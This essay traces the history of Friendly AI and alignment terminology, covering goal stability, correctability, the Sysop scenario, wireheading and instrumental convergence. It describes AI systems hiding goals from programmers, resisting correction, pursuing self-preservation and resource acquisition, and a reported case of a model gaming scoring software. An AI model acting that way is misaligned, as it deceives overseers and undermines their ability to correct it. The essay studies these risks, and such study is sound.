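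The argument shows that a Friendly AI would not deliberately give up its goal, but the AI could still lose it by accident if it misjudged the effect of a change to its own code. Its early versions would be the worst at judging such changes. The argument also applies to any other goal, so an AI that wanted only to play chess would protect that goal just as carefully. In his two questions of 28 September, Yudkowsky asked how a good goal might weaken and how programmers could replace a bad one. He asked for basic features of the design or programming method and ruled out ad hoc patches.

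### Could the subgoals take over?

An AI that plays chess learns openings, tactics and endgames, and nearly all of this is the same whether its supergoal is Friendliness or hostility. Over time it develops detailed skills for its subgoals, while its idea of Friendliness is rarely used and stays simple and brittle. Yudkowsky asked whether a later, superintelligent version might then put the subgoals ahead of Friendliness.

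Dan Fabulich replied two hours later that it would, and that this was "a feature, not a bug". He wanted the AI to work out its own goals. He saw truth as its real aim and hoped it would keep Friendliness in mind along the way. Fabulich thus accepted the loss of Friendliness as the top goal instead of trying to prevent it.

Yudkowsky's answer in *Creating Friendly AI* began with the design's treatment of a subgoal as only a belief that one thing leads to another. Studying chess gives the AI thousands of new beliefs about how to win, but none of them is a reason to value winning for its own sake. The AI would also keep track of how Friendly it was being to the people around it, so its knowledge of Friendliness would grow along with its other knowledge.

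Yudkowsky also saw a danger in habits. He imagined a programmer who asks the AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53. After eight weeks the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, used to starting with "six", answers "Six-thirteen". Yudkowsky chose a mistake that no person would make so that readers would not imagine a human craving for power. He argued that the AI would have reason to avoid such errors, because habits that ignore the situation interfere with its goal. It could record which subgoal each shortcut served and discard the shortcut when the subgoal no longer applied. It could also predict where a habit might do harm and avoid forming it.

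He admitted one serious exception, a habit that affected the AI's decisions about its own goals. Such a habit could cause a catastrophic failure, so the AI should make every decision about its goals consciously. He also expected many harmless errors to appear before a dangerous one. This is much more reassuring if development takes years than in the hard takeoff he was designing for, where programmers might have only hours to notice the pattern.

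The bigger limitation is that his answer requires an AI whose beliefs and goals are separate. In his design, rewarding a useful way of thinking could not change the supergoal or wipe out whole systems of thought. He said it could do either in a neural network. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and training adjusts their knowledge and motivation together, in the same set of numbers, so his solution does not apply to them, although the question he was trying to answer still does.

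### Getting an AI to accept a correction

The second question was how to change an AI's existing goals. Suppose an AI has supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers realize that G3 was a mistake. Judged by the AI's present goals, stopping them from removing G3 is better than letting them, because its future self will then pursue all three goals instead of two.

Fabulich suggested shutting down a primitive AI and starting again, or giving it the goal of doing what its programmers ask even when they change their minds. The first option works only while the programmers can still shut the AI down. The second replaces one fixed goal with another, which the AI may also fulfil in the wrong way. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, an AI that wants its programmer to be satisfied with its goals proposes to rewire the programmer's brain.

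Yudkowsky's own solution was *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, so the description can be wrong, just as a description of the sky can be. It treats what the programmers tell it as evidence. He had sketched the idea on 18 September, when he imagined telling the AI, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger."

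In his worked example, the AI considers 100,000 possible worlds, and an action X is Friendly in 90,000 of them. The AI expects the programmers to comment on X in most worlds and to rarely be wrong.

| What the programmers say about X | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Chance that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
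| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One objection from the programmers lowers the chance that X is Friendly from 90% to 0.1%. Suppose X is the pursuit of G3. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, an AI that ignores its programmers and keeps G3 will be wrong in 10,000. An AI that drops G3 whenever they object will be wrong in only 1,009: 9 in which they object by mistake and 1,000 in which G3 is bad but they don't object. The AI therefore has a reason to let its programmers correct it even before it knows whether they will object.

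This reason weakens as the AI becomes more certain. In the example, an objection is 9,000 times as likely if X is unFriendly as if it is Friendly. An AI that began with odds of a million to one that X was Friendly would still give odds of 111 to one after the objection, a 99.1% chance that the programmers were wrong. If it acted on its own estimate, it would overrule them. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to follow human decisions even when it thought they were mistaken, because the AI was more likely to be wrong than the humans were. This requires the AI to accept that judgment about itself, which a badly built AI might not do.

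The AI's trust in its programmers is also circular, because it relies partly on their word that their statements are reliable. Yudkowsky conceded that this circularity could not be removed, but did not think it fatal, since the AI could test whether the programmers were right about other things. He also warned that attaching probabilities to supergoals was not enough. Unless the programmers defined the system very carefully, the AI might really be pursuing whatever signal raised or lowered the probabilities.

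It is also unclear what the AI is supposed to be learning about. People who disagree about the color of the sky can look at it, but there may be nothing comparable to look at when they disagree about right and wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller could settle the dispute by finding out which side is safer. He admitted that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people argued entirely on such factual grounds. Still, he hoped that moral reasoning depended on enough shared facts and shared human nature for different programming teams to end up with the same Friendly AI. Otherwise, the AI's final goals would depend on whose statements it learned from.

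### An AI that hides its goals

*Frontiers of Friendly AI* also included a bonus problem about whether programmers could discover a mistake so bad that the AI not only protects its original goals but realizes it must do so in secret. Fabulich thought they could inspect a primitive AI, but that this would soon become infeasible and they could then only watch the AI closely and question it, as they would a person.

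Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" for AI in 2001. If the hardware is fully predictable and the programmers record every input with its exact timing, they can later reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. An AI that decides to hide something must then evade both existing tools and any invented later, because programmers can reconstruct the moment of decision. However, checking the AI's entire history would take as much computing as the AI had used since it was first run, which only very rich projects could afford.

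Yudkowsky's less demanding version relied on the AI's help. While the AI was still Friendly, it would work with the programmers to build a system that recorded readable summaries of its thoughts in storage it could not alter. If a later version of the AI decided to deceive people, the system would record that decision before the AI could act on it. A Friendly AI would want this safeguard because it would know that it might go wrong. He noted that the method worked only if the wish to hide appeared in the summaries and a human reader could recognize it.

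### What people meant by "Friendly AI"

*Creating Friendly AI* already used the term in several senses. Yudkowsky defined it by behavior, as AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and said he did not mean any particular mechanism, such as a copy of human friendship. Yet most of the document describes one design. He also wrote of "the field of Friendly AI", and the thread in which Broderick commented in October 2000 was titled "'friendly AI' research". The term's use for a design, a result and a field therefore did not develop in separate stages, and later writers used whichever sense they needed.

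Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, separated two of these senses: "Friendliness is the end; FAI [Friendly AI] theory is the means." He also gave a "misleading terminology alert" about the term "Artificial Intelligence". He thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. An optimization process steers the world towards some target and need not resemble a human mind.

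"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) changed the goal of Friendly AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky had spoken mainly of respecting each person's choices, but under the new proposal the AI might refuse a dangerous request that the person would predictably regret. In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used *volition* for what Fred would want if he knew the facts. He proposed that the first Friendly AI work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes agreed, and would need much stronger agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent it.

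His view of the difficulties had changed too. He now thought that keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was fairly straightforward in theory. Choosing something good for the AI to do was harder. Hardest of all was finding any framework for its goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity. He complained that people preferred to argue about what Friendliness should contain because that was the easiest part to argue about. (A year earlier, Bill Hibbard's *SIAI critique* had set off a lively discussion of the institute's guidelines on SL4.)

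Academic writers used milder versions of the idea. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) called for "human-friendly motivations", a phrase that needs no special definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, used Yudkowsky's term with the capital F. Its passage on the subject, as quoted in a 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, credits him with the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while recognizing that their designs may have flaws. But it defines friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans", which covers only half of Yudkowsky's definition, since an AI that did nothing would harm nobody.

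Wikipedia defined Friendly AI as any general AI that would have a positive rather than negative effect on humanity. Taken literally, this includes an AI that turns out well by luck, because the definition has no requirement about design. Yudkowsky wanted good results for a reason that programmers could understand in advance.

In the press, "friendly" went back to its everyday meaning. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on a conference of about 600 people for the magazine *Reason*. He wrote that the Singularity Institute's main goal was to make sure that smarter-than-human AI would be "friendly to humans". An AI that kept people as pets, well fed and affectionately confined, might be friendly in this everyday sense, but it would not be Friendly, because they had not agreed to it.

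### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed its terminology within a few weeks. Its drafts of a research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, recalled in a LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, that Russell had suggested "alignment" to the institute that year. The staff dropped "value" from "value alignment" because they didn't want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. When another participant later asked Russell, he said he had not coined the name.

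The researcher known as davidad traced the next steps in *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in an essay of November 2014, Yudkowsky adopted "AI alignment" in 2015, and Christiano used it in 2016, though he still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem. "AI alignment" became common in 2018, when Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment and the Alignment Forum opened. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed in 2020. Davidad also found "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which had only 18 citations. Russell may have got the phrase from that paper, but nobody has shown that he did. He later preferred other names, including "the control problem".

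"Friendly" implied that an AI should be good for people in general, while "alignment" describes a relation between an AI and somebody's intentions or values without specifying whose. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't call it AI alignment* defined alignment as the technical problem of building highly capable systems that produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". Under that definition, an AI that faithfully helps a dictator stay in power is aligned with him, but it is not Friendly, because it helps him coerce everyone else.

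An AI can also be Friendly without being aligned, if alignment is defined by what its creators want. Yudkowsky's ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, so it would refuse a cruel order they gave in good faith. Some people instead use "alignment" to mean agreement with human values, which is closer to Friendliness but leaves open which values count.

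"Alignment" also applies to much weaker systems than "Friendly AI", which the 2001 definition limits to AIs advanced enough to make plans in the real world. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted honest answers is misaligned, even if it has no plans. Researchers can therefore measure how well aligned today's models are, but nobody has yet built an AI that could sensibly be tested for Friendliness in the full sense.

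The meaning of the newer term, "alignment", has also shifted. In the 2026 essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a researcher recalled writing in a 2021 thesis that "AI alignment" referred more specifically than "AI safety" to preventing existential catastrophe. Five years later, a colleague described their own work to the researcher as "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

One reader of *Alignment and Safety, part one* still preferred "friendliness" to both "alignment" and "safety". The reader argued that an ant doesn't care how well a vastly more intelligent being is aligned with its goals, as long as that being is friendly to ants. The reader liked the word because it suggests a disposition and an active choice to be kind. Yudkowsky had capitalized "Friendly" partly to avoid that meaning.

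## The Sysop scenario and other terms that stayed on the lists

A system operator, or *sysop*, was the person who ran a shared computer or an online bulletin board. In the *Sysop scenario*, a Friendly superintelligence similarly manages all the matter in the Solar System. Each person owns an equal share and can use it for almost anything, including becoming superintelligent. The Sysop carries out people's requests unless they would kill somebody, use more than the person's share or alter someone against their will. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called it a "living peace treaty" with the power to enforce itself. Subscribers argued about the idea for more than two years, but the term hardly spread beyond the lists.

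### A treaty for a thousand minds

The earliest use of the term found so far is in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), dated 12 March 2000, which mentions a "Sysop Mind". Yudkowsky was trying to reopen a discussion with den Otter from some months before, so he may have used the term earlier. Den Otter distrusted AI and wanted a group of people to upload themselves simultaneously and become superintelligent together.

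The next day Yudkowsky asked what a thousand such people would do afterwards. If attack was easier than defence, as he expected from history, they would fight until only one was left. They could instead build a Sysop to divide the resources and keep them from harming one another. But then they would be trusting an AI after all, so they might as well build one that protected everybody.

Yudkowsky put each person's chance of winning the fight at 0.1%, and guessed that a Sysop might have a 30% chance of working. Someone who only wanted to survive would choose the Sysop. But the winner of the fight gets the whole Solar System, a thousand times as much as each person gets under a Sysop. Someone who valued resources strictly by quantity would prefer to fight, because a 0.1% chance of a thousand shares averages one share, while a 30% chance of one share averages only 0.3. Yudkowsky answered that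 nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. On his figures, the Sysop is the better choice as long as the whole Solar System is worth less than 300 times as much to a person as a thousandth of it.

In 2001 Yudkowsky gave a more general argument for a Sysop. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, uploaded people live peacefully in independent computer communities called polises. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if each new AI ran its own polis. If attack was easier than defence, an aggressor would eventually appear and destroy the others. If each AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one would be 63% among 100 AIs and 95% among 300. If defence was easier, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of minds in a "hell polis" and nobody could break in to stop it. A Sysop underneath all the polises would prevent both outcomes.

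### Why an operating system?

Programs on a shared computer normally reach its memory and disks through the operating system, which refuses requests that would interfere with other users. The Sysop would control access to matter in the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do anything he likes with his own matter, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy.

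Yudkowsky also used the image to support his argument about war. He wrote that attack might beat defence in the physical world, but not in software, where a program can act only through the system that runs it. He hoped the image would make the Sysop less frightening, and told den Otter, "Don't think of it as an enemy; think of it as an Operating System." Den Otter replied that, as a Windows 95 user, he knew operating systems could be enemies too.

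But the comparison makes the Sysop's job look easier than it is. An operating system can tell whether a program is using another program's memory by looking up who owns it. Harm is much harder to detect. Suppose a man persuades a woman to sign over her share of the Solar System. To decide whether this is a gift or a swindle, a Sysop would have to judge what he told her and what she understood. Yudkowsky conceded that his operating system for matter was "not literally an OS" and would need superintelligence, though his main reason for requiring superintelligence was that he expected people to break into anything simpler.

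### The Transition Guide

A *Transition Guide* was a Friendly AI that had become superintelligent and would see humanity through the change. Its job was temporary, and a Sysop was one arrangement that might follow. Yudkowsky thought the Guide would probably develop nanotechnology, turn itself into a Sysop or build one, and let everyone choose between uploading, which came with a six-billionth of the Solar System, and staying on Earth. Anyone who later created a child would have to give it enough computing power to live on, so that population growth would not lead to poverty. But the Guide might also decide that a Sysop was a bad idea, or that it should not acquire so much power.

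Yudkowsky had not always left this decision to the AI. In March 2000 he wrote of building a seed AI with "Sysop instructions". By September he thought that a friendly AI would arrive at the scenario without being told to, and in December 2001 he called the scenario a prediction rather than a decision. He wrote that its only use was to show that war between superhuman minds, a known problem, had at least one conceivable solution.

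This change made the scenario harder to criticize. If someone showed that a Sysop would do harm, its defenders could reply that a Friendly AI would not create one. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, gave roughly this answer in August 2001 and added that the AI could change its mind later. The answer assumes that the AI is Friendly and judges correctly, which many critics doubted.

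### Could it understand people?

On 14 September 2000, Samantha Atkins objected on the Extropians list that the Sysop would have to settle people's conflicts "without having ever experienced what it is to be us". If its makers trained it to model people well enough to do this wisely, she argued, it might pick up some human troubles itself. She also asked where its goals would come from, and how anyone would learn that they were dangerous before it was too late. She did not see how it could establish its "Pax SysOp" without violence to at least part of humanity.

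Dan Fabulich replied that people who train dogs do not start thinking like dogs. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people have to understand one another through their own emotions because they cannot work out in the abstract what another brain will do. He said a seed AI with the "source code for emotions" could simulate an emotion about as easily as it could have one, so it would not need to have it.

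Two days later, Atkins asked how the AI would get this source code, which Yudkowsky's explanation had assumed was available. She doubted that the AI could fully grasp how people feel without uploading at least a few of them. Language models have since weakened her objection, because they learn a great deal about how people react from what people write.

Atkins also asked whether a friendly AI may override people "for our own good". Better predictions wouldn't settle that. Suppose a brother and sister both want the house they grew up in. An AI might predict exactly how unhappy each would be without it and still not know whether that unhappiness should count for more than having looked after their parents. Having lived as a person wouldn't settle it either, since people disagree about such questions. Atkins was right that the Sysop lacked something, but it lacked a standard for weighing people's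 claims more than it lacked experience of human life.

The 2001 version avoided many such choices because the Sysop mostly enforced shares and a few rights. But the Sysop still had to decide who had rights. In March 2001 Justin Corwin asked whether it would stop him from simulating minds of roughly human intelligence, letting most of them get hurt in an experiment, and then deleting them. Yudkowsky replied by asking how Corwin would like to discover that he was a simulation with no rights. That question can move a person because he imagines himself in the simulated mind's place. An AI without such empathy would need another reason to protect those minds.

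Several people worried that the AI would misread its instructions. Yudkowsky replied that its builders would face this problem long before they got to the Sysop, perhaps when teaching the AI to count to three. Early practice would help with mistakes people can easily see, but less with situations that arise only once an AI controls the Solar System.

### Power and freedom

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override, but he thought the public anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one. Den Otter compared the Sysop to a government that puts a chip in everyone to correct their behavior. Yudkowsky answered that such a government would be unacceptable because people are corruptible, but that an AI had no more reason to become corrupt than a robot had to lust after women. Even if he was right about corruption,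 an incorruptible AI can still be mistaken, and nobody would be able to overrule it.

Alex Future Bokov preferred an "EarthWeb", which would combine the judgments of many people through markets and reputations. He thought it would be easier to build and, by definition, friendly to human goals. Yudkowsky had no confidence in any process in which humans were the only intelligent parts, and expected six billion people "shouting their prejudices at top volume".

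Eugene Leitl asked how much computing the Sysop would need to predict what a whole society might do. Yudkowsky replied that it did not need to, just as Leitl could cross a street safely without predicting everything. But drivers are not usually trying to hit pedestrians, while some of the Sysop's citizens might be superintelligences looking for gaps in its rules. Anders Sandberg developed the objection in August 2001. He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because no ruler can know what everybody wants. He argued that a Sysop would have to handle about as much information as the rest of society put together, and would have to grow whenever society became more complex. Society would then either stop growing or spend most of its resources monitoring itself.

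In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) disliked the idea that a Sysop could tell him what he couldn't do with computing material his own nanobots had made. Yudkowsky challenged critics to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do but a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger pointed out that the Sysop would presumably have to outthink any group of its clients, in case they conspired against it. Becoming more intelligent than the Sysop may therefore be an answer to Yudkowsky's challenge.

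### Controlled ascent, wisdom tournaments and the Bayesian Boundary

*Creating Friendly AI* also introduced terms for keeping an AI safe while it developed. In a *controlled ascent*, an AI that starts improving unusually fast slows down until its programmers catch up. Yudkowsky thought this might be necessary because a hard takeoff depends on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting itself, not on whether the work on Friendliness is finished.

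He proposed an "improvements counter" for primitive systems. Suppose an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, and the programmers reset the counter whenever they have checked its work. At 50,000 unchecked improvements, the AI stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The programmers could take two weeks off, since the 14,000 improvements made in that time would be well below the first threshold. He acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements. A more mature AI might also remove the counter, like any other rule that served none of its purposes.

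The nearest modern idea is the *capability threshold* in AI companies' safety frameworks, a level of ability at which a company commits to adding safeguards or stopping. Companies test what a model can do, so they don't have to count improvements of very different sizes. But they run these tests between stages of development, so they can notice a change later than a counter that checks every one.

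In a *wisdom tournament*, an AI works out what it would have done if it had been biased, misinformed or less intelligent, or even had an instinct to kill. Programmers can prepare an AI only for problems they foresee, and Yudkowsky wanted evidence that it could also cope with surprises. He thought running a hostile version would be far too dangerous, so the AI would instead imagine its altered self, watch all of that self's thoughts, and stop if the imagined self began planning to escape.

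Modern developers do something similar in *red-teaming*, where people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. The main difference is that in a wisdom tournament the AI tests itself, so a deceptive AI could report that it had passed.

The *Bayesian Boundary* is the point at which an AI can predict everything its programmers might tell it, so their statements give it no new evidence. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI past this point would act on what they would have said for good reasons. He thought programmers could delay a takeoff only until the AI crossed the boundary. The closest idea in later work is *fully updated deference*, the problem of an AI that stops deferring to people once it has learned all it can from them.

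### Why "singleton" spread and "Sysop" did not

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A Sysop would be a singleton, but so would a world government able to enforce its decisions, or an AI that had killed everyone and taken over the Solar System. Because the word does not imply that the agency is good or that it is an AI, people who disagree on those points can still use it to discuss whether one power will come to dominate the world. Yudkowsky wrote of a "singleton substrate" in the December 2001 message.

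People argued about the particular future that the term "Sysop" implied. Damien Broderick suggested "Custodian" and "Steward", among other names, but found the idea rather offensive under any of them. Yudkowsky objected that such names brought in human ideas of authority. He thought Worley's "Unix Scenario", in which the controlling process is not conscious, was less likely to mislead people in this way but also less plausible. In May 2002, Wei Dai still wrote about the Sysop's "users", while Leitl called them "serfs".

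Most of the terms that failed depended on an image familiar to list members or on one proposed design. "Sysop" meant most to people who had used shared computers. An improvements counter suited a program like Eurisko, which changed itself in separate steps, and a wisdom tournament required an AI that could inspect its own thoughts. "Transition Guide" had no use unless somebody built a Friendly AI. The AI box experiment of 2002, a role-play about whether a confined AI could talk its way out, did not depend on a particular design. The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* still describes it.

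"Sysop" now appears mainly in recollections of the period. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) recalls Yudkowsky proposing a Sysop to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001, and contrasts this with his current call for a global ban on superintelligence.

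## Early examples of goal systems going wrong

Some ideas from *Creating Friendly AI* lasted much longer than the Sysop, including its "failures of Friendliness", ways a capable AI could end up doing something its programmers never wanted. The table of contents Yudkowsky posted on 18 April 2001 already listed "wireheading", "non-malicious mistake", "subgoal stomp" and "convergent subgoals".

### The subgoal stomp

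A *subgoal stomp* happens when an AI pursues a means in a way that ruins the end. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. To get more computing power for the search, the AI turns all the matter in the Solar System into "computronium", material that does nothing but compute. This kills everyone, including the person who asked.

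A Friendly AI would work on the problem only as a way to help the people who asked. It would destroy them only if it didn't look far enough ahead or knew too little to foresee what the conversion would do to them. Yudkowsky compared this mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks. He proposed a first check that takes little computation, which was to estimate how many grams of matter an action would affect. Plans to drop a refrigerator from a third-floor window or take apart a planet would both make the AI examine the consequences more closely.

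Such checks have a gap he called *autonomic blindness*. An AI might damage its whole memory through a million small decisions, each changing one 64-kilobyte block and seeming too minor to examine. He expected a mature AI to notice such patterns in its own behavior. For a younger one, he suggested examining a random sample of its small decisions.

The same catastrophe could happen if programmers made solving the Riemann hypothesis the AI's only supergoal. They want a proof that somebody can read, and they wouldn't kill six billion people to get it, but they have left both facts out of the goal. Yudkowsky thought this mistake would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he noted that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed subtler versions of it.

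"Subgoal stomp" is a poor name for this second case, because the AI has no higher goal for a subgoal to stomp on. Greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem. An AI that wants to help people will avoid killing them if it looks further ahead, but an AI that wants only a proof will use its foresight to get one.

Later writers usually credit the Riemann example to Marvin Minsky. The 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook credits him with the idea that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Yudkowsky used the example nine years earlier without mentioning Minsky. He introduced it as something a sceptic "may raise", which suggests people were already using it in arguments. Minsky had been in the audience for Yudkowsky's talk in 2000, so either man could have got it from the other, or both from somebody else.

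### The non-malicious mistake

In a *non-malicious mistake*, the AI has the right goal but fails to achieve it, perhaps because of a false belief or an unforeseen side effect. Yudkowsky considered this one of the least frightening failures because the AI would see that the result was bad by its own standards, then find and fix the cause. A young AI could also put off a dangerous action for weeks until its software or hardware improved, whereas people often have to take risks because their rivals do.

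He expected plenty of warning, as with bad habits. Programmers would see perhaps a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged Friendliness, and several dozen obvious catastrophic failures before one that nobody noticed. In his "Nightmare Scenario", an innocent error wipes out the goal system unnoticed. The AI is too immature to find the error in its own code but clever enough to hide the problem from its programmers.

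This reassurance works best for errors that show up in small tasks as well as large ones, such as bad arithmetic. An AI with the wrong goal might behave well in the laboratory only because it could not yet do anything else, so its record there would be poor evidence that its goal was right. Yudkowsky made this argument himself two years later, against the computer scientist Bill Hibbard.

### Wireheading

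An AI *wireheads* when it raises its own measure of success without achieving what the measure was for. The term comes from experiments on rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains, which James Olds and Peter Milner first reported in 1954. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2009) recounted in *AGI-08 Talk* that the rats refused food and sex and kept pressing a button that stimulated them. The hero of Larry Niven's novel *The Ringworld Engineers*, published about two decades before Yudkowsky's document, is a "wirehead", addicted to an electric current in his brain.

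Omohundro's example was a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess, but a false count wouldn't help it if its goal is to win games.

Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2001, in reply to people who thought every AI would wirehead. They argued that whatever part of a mind registers success must be its real goal, so an AI would fill solar systems with memory to store an ever larger "pleasure counter". He answered that if the AI confused success with the counter, it should also confuse the counter with its belief about the counter, and so on with no obvious place to stop. He also argued that an AI that judged changes to itself by its present goals would not want to wirehead. If it imagined a future in which its goal system had broken down and left it with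 enormous pleasure, it would think "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!"

Lenat's program Eurisko had already done something like this. It gave each of its rules of thumb a score called "Worth", and in a 1983 paper that Yudkowsky quoted, Lenat described a rule whose Worth quickly rose to nearly the maximum of 999. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its Worth although it had discovered nothing. Lenat found this hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any safeguard he wrote into the program, so he finally put a small part of the code where they could not change it. Another rule stated that all the rules invented by the machine were terrible and should be deleted, but Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first.

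Yudkowsky thought protected code would probably work for any AI in its early stages, but not for one that could rewrite itself completely. He expected a moderately mature AI to recognize Eurisko's tricks as bad. But Eurisko had no representation of what its Worth scores were for. It favored rules with high scores, so a rule that faked its score did better than one with an accurate score. The "Uh oh" argument applies only to an AI that can compare its score with the purpose of the score and cares about that purpose.

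Modern training also favors whatever scores well. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, instead of writing a fast program as asked, o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. On another set of tasks, where it usually could not see how the scoring worked, it cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behavior, it answered no. METR's scores were not the rewards OpenAI had used in training, so this was not strictly wireheading, though o3 probably learned the habit from similar training. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence across many systems of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the wording of a task but defeating its purpose.

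### Convergent subgoals

Yudkowsky called a subgoal *convergent* if it serves many different supergoals and so tends to appear even if nobody designs it in. His most obvious example was becoming more effective. An AI need not value its own survival, however. Its goals are served if the future contains something effective that shares them, and staying in operation is a simple way to bring that about. Another AI with the same goals and abilities would do just as well, even if it came from the star Aldebaran.

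He thought programmers could use some convergent subgoals, including self-enhancement, curiosity and something like a sense of beauty, but should avoid others. A Friendly AI should not try to preserve its present goals, because it might need to learn better ones. It also should not turn human bodies into computronium, which would be a convergent subgoal for any AI that could use more computing power. The AI might gain very little from using the last of the Solar System's matter, but it would still do so unless it had a reason to leave things as they were.

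He did not think any of this was a "killer problem" for Friendly AI. He wrote that a subgoal has no "magical powers" in a particular goal system just because many other systems converge on it. An AI that cares about people will not dismantle them merely because most other AIs would. He found the idea useful mainly for predicting what an AI would do if Friendliness failed. There were also exceptions, since an AI that wants to end its own existence won't try to survive, and one whose goal can be achieved once and for all has no reason to continue afterwards.

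Omohundro made the warning much more general. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which he posted in November 2007 and published the following February, defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his talk of March 2008, he began with economics. A machine that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without getting anywhere it liked better. Omohundro argued that a machine able to improve itself would remove such weaknesses and end up acting as if it maximized a *utility function*, a single score for how desirable each outcome is. To get a high score, it would protect the function from changes, protect itself and acquire resources.

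Omohundro argued that even a chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He doubted that programmers could prevent this with barriers. If they made the robot feel sick at the thought of changing its own code, for example, it might build another program to do the work instead.

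Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its current name, *instrumental convergence*, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some means improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggested an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

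| | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Effectiveness, curiosity, computing power | Self-improvement, self-protection, resources | Self-preservation, better thinking and technology, resources |
| Strength of the claim | True of many goal systems, but need not hold for any particular one | True of almost every sufficiently powerful AI unless somebody counteracts it | Likely for many agents, depending on their goals and situation |
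| Keeping one's present goals | Common, but a Friendly AI should not do it | Nearly universal, with three odd exceptions | Common, with exceptions such as winning others' trust |

Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed about goals that an AI can finish. According to Yudkowsky, an AI that has done its one job has no reason to go on existing. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that it had made 32. If each check halved the chance of an undetected mistake, the chance would never reach zero, so the AI would always have a reason to check again.

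In other ways Bostrom's version was more cautious than Omohundro's. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom also warned that we do not fully understand how other powerful agents would change the argument.

Bostrom credited Omohundro with "two pioneering papers" on the subject but didn't mention Yudkowsky's 2001 passage, which contains the central idea. The Riemann example doesn't appear in Omohundro's talk or in Bostrom's paper, where the example is calculating the decimals of pi.

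Recent work favors the weaker claims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's objection, based on decision theory, that an agent with randomly selected desires would be merely biased towards choices such as keeping its options open. If so, we can expect convergence from a typical agent but can't be sure of it in a particular one. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers can now also test the idea on language models that use tools and carry out tasks with many steps.

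### Hibbard's objection about politics

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought people should give machines a concern for human happiness. He presented the idea in a short article, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), and then in a book of the same name. He proposed using human happiness as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns which behavior brings it more reward.

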